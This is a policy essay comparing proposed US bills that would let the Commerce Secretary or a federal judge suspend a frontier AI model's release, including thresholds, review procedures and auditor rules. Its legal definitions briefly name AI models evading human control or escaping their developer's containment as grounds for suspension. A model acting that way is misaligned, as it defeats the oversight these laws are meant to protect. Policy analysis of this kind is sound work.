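Preparation works well against hacking. In the example, the first program was safe before the release, and most of the work on the second was done. But preparation depends on a defence that can be in place before the release. If a model could help someone design a new pathogen, a health agency could watch for unusual outbreaks and stock up on medicines, but 45 days would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, where notice is most useful.

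Existing law gives officials and others some ways to act on what they learn. A developer that released a model after a written warning would find it harder to argue in a negligence case that the harm was unforeseeable. States can also sue. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a report that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. But damages come after the harm, and a court may take months to decide a novel case. An official who has only a few days may instead stretch a law written for something else, as the Commerce Department arguably did with export controls in June 2026.

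Some evidence suggests that information leads to better law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says the company changed a draft bill after the AI security incidents of summer 2026. The draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model and require reports when a model breaks out of its containment. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, calls the first change a big improvement that would have been politically impossible before. But this knowledge came from incidents that had already happened, Congress has yet to pass such a law, and legislation cannot help with a launch six weeks away.

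Another reply is that someone should be able to stop a release, but not the officials who receive notices. Officials who believe that a model will kill people but have no lawful way to stop it will be tempted to misuse whatever influence they have. If they can take their evidence to someone with a limited power to suspend the model, they have less excuse for threatening the developer by telephone.

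A legal power to stop a release would help only in cases serious enough for it to apply. The officials who wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a small group of users published no evidence that a wider launch would cause mass deaths. If the power had a high legal threshold, they would probably still have had to make the same informal request. The power would also let officials threaten to go to court, and a developer might delay a launch in response, just as some companies abandon mergers when regulators threaten to sue.

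### Bills that would create a stopping power

Lawmakers and Anthropic have proposed several versions of a power to stop a release. Bills built around a fixed review period, such as the American AI Security Act, combine testing a model and stopping its release in one process. The proposals below would let the government intervene when it finds a danger.

| Proposal | Who may act | Evidence needed | Duration | Review |
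|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | A hearing within the department; a federal court can review a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set threshold | Not given in published accounts | The judge decides before any suspension |
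| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft (Senate) | The government; its exact powers were still under discussion in September | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Not given in published accounts | The developer can challenge the decision in federal court |

The Center for American Progress also names the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to deal with these problems, but does not say who could act under it, for how long, or subject to what review. As of December 2026, with the current Congress about to end, none of these proposals is known to have become law.

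### The FRONTIER Act: the Commerce Secretary acts first

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

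The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

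The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met.

In the hospital example, suppose he serves a provisional order on 17 March, the day before release, and says that it will end when the second program is repaired. If the repairs finish on time, he must lift the order on 30 March. The order would delay the release for the 12 days until the program is repaired, much as the polite request was meant to do.

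The same power could harm a developer that had done nothing wrong. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving its application. He has to show adequate evidence for the order, but he also chooses the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order until he issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted, and if he then lets it lapse, no court may ever examine the evidence for it.

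Final orders receive more scrutiny than provisional ones. The federal district court in Washington can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the Secretary must publish it, with some redactions. Congress receives every order, including provisional ones, within three days. A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding for each renewal.

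Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. Even a telephone call might count, because the bill refers to "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a release, though a court could decide that a mere request does not qualify. An official who cited a different ground, such as foreign policy, might avoid the clause unless the developer could prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

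The bill gives officials less visibility than they need to use their stopping power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, developers must publish a report on a new model before or when they deploy it, so officials might first read about a danger on launch day. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also employ a licensed auditor with access to their records at any time. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Smaller developers don't have to employ an auditor, so one could publish a dangerous model's weights before the Secretary knew about the danger.

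### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

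Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be suspended, and only a federal district judge in Washington could order it. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

Several AI safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that it would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than today. That depends on which existing government powers the draft would leave in place. Cimino said it does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would take little power away from the government, but it also might not prevent another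 directive like the one against Fable 5.

The draft's bar on other agencies would then protect developers less than it appears to. The Center for American Progress recommends disclosure and court review, which would avoid this problem because they would apply no matter which law the government used.

Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

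### The Senate draft: powers still under negotiation

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been negotiating a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

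The Senate talks had stalled by late September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not introduce their draft before the November election, though Semafor had earlier described it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, later relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

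### A secretary's order or a judge's

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in whether a model stays available while the developer and the department are in dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can be off the market until the developer wins, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps it available until the department persuades a judge.

Mowshowitz prefers to take a dangerous model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. Cimino says Anthropic also wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, and compares its approach to workplace safety law. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary asks a federal court to stop an imminent danger. Before hearing from the employer, the court can issue a temporary order that expires within five days. A similar procedure for AI would remove much of the difference in speed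 between the two approaches, since the judge could act in hours and hear the developer later that week.

Speed matters most when a developer is about to publish weights, because an order that comes an hour late may be useless. A two-day delay in stopping a hosted model could allow serious misuse, but the developer can still switch the model off. An order before any hearing is therefore easier to justify for weights than for a hosted service. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary forbid one form of access but not another, though it applies the same test to both.

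A judge is also less likely than a cabinet secretary to have a quarrel with the developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its rulemaking and shutdown powers. But in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says limiting those powers might make sense if one did not trust the executive to use them responsibly. They would be the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a company he disliked, which Anthropic has more reason to fear than most companies.

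Judges are limited by the evidence the parties bring them. Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator misses a danger, the department will have little to show the judge. A separate notice to CAISI, with access to test the model, would give the government its own evidence.

### Thresholds, authorship and the path to licensing

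Critics who want stronger regulation fear that nobody would use these powers. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks any reasonable person would want reported.

Neither point settles the matter, because a suspension would require a foreseeable risk of such harm, not harm that has already happened. The risk must also be imminent, which may be harder to show. In the hospital example, testers could show that the model can break into a program that controls patients' medicine, and that an attack on several hospitals could injure more than 50 people. A sceptical judge might still ask who was planning such an attack. Cimino says the thresholds came from California law and that it is probably time to reconsider them.

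A law can set a low threshold for reporting and a high one for stopping a release. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the FRONTIER Act lets the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events". The bill requires developers to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. The post treats this gap as a limitation, but people who want visibility without a veto would probably welcome it.

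Critics also distrust rules that the regulated companies help to write. Anthropic drafted a bill that makes it hard to suspend its models and lets developers pay their own evaluators. The draft would also override some state disclosure laws, so officials in those states might learn less than they do now. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The FRONTIER Act deals with this more fully. The government would license the auditors and set conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's own auditors would report every year on the licensed auditors' independence.

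Anthropic wrote the draft, which is a reason to read it carefully but does not make it wrong. The company knows from experience how a suspension works, and a rival that had never faced one might not have thought to put a judge in charge.

People who oppose a veto worry that a narrow power will grow into licensing. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary define a restriction by the absence of particular safeguards, so he could in effect require a developer to add a certain filter before releasing a model. If he did this often, other developers would add the filter in advance or ask the department what it wanted.

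The auditors could have a similar effect. The government must revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives auditors a strong reason to recommend more safeguards than they think necessary. An auditor cannot forbid a release, but a developer that ignores its advice risks being referred to the Secretary.

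Congress could also widen the power later. Sexton already criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before public release. Adding that requirement would take only a short amendment, like the one that ended the practice of letting medical devices go on sale if the regulator did not respond. If the power to block releases expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it, legislators would at least have to look at how officials had used it.
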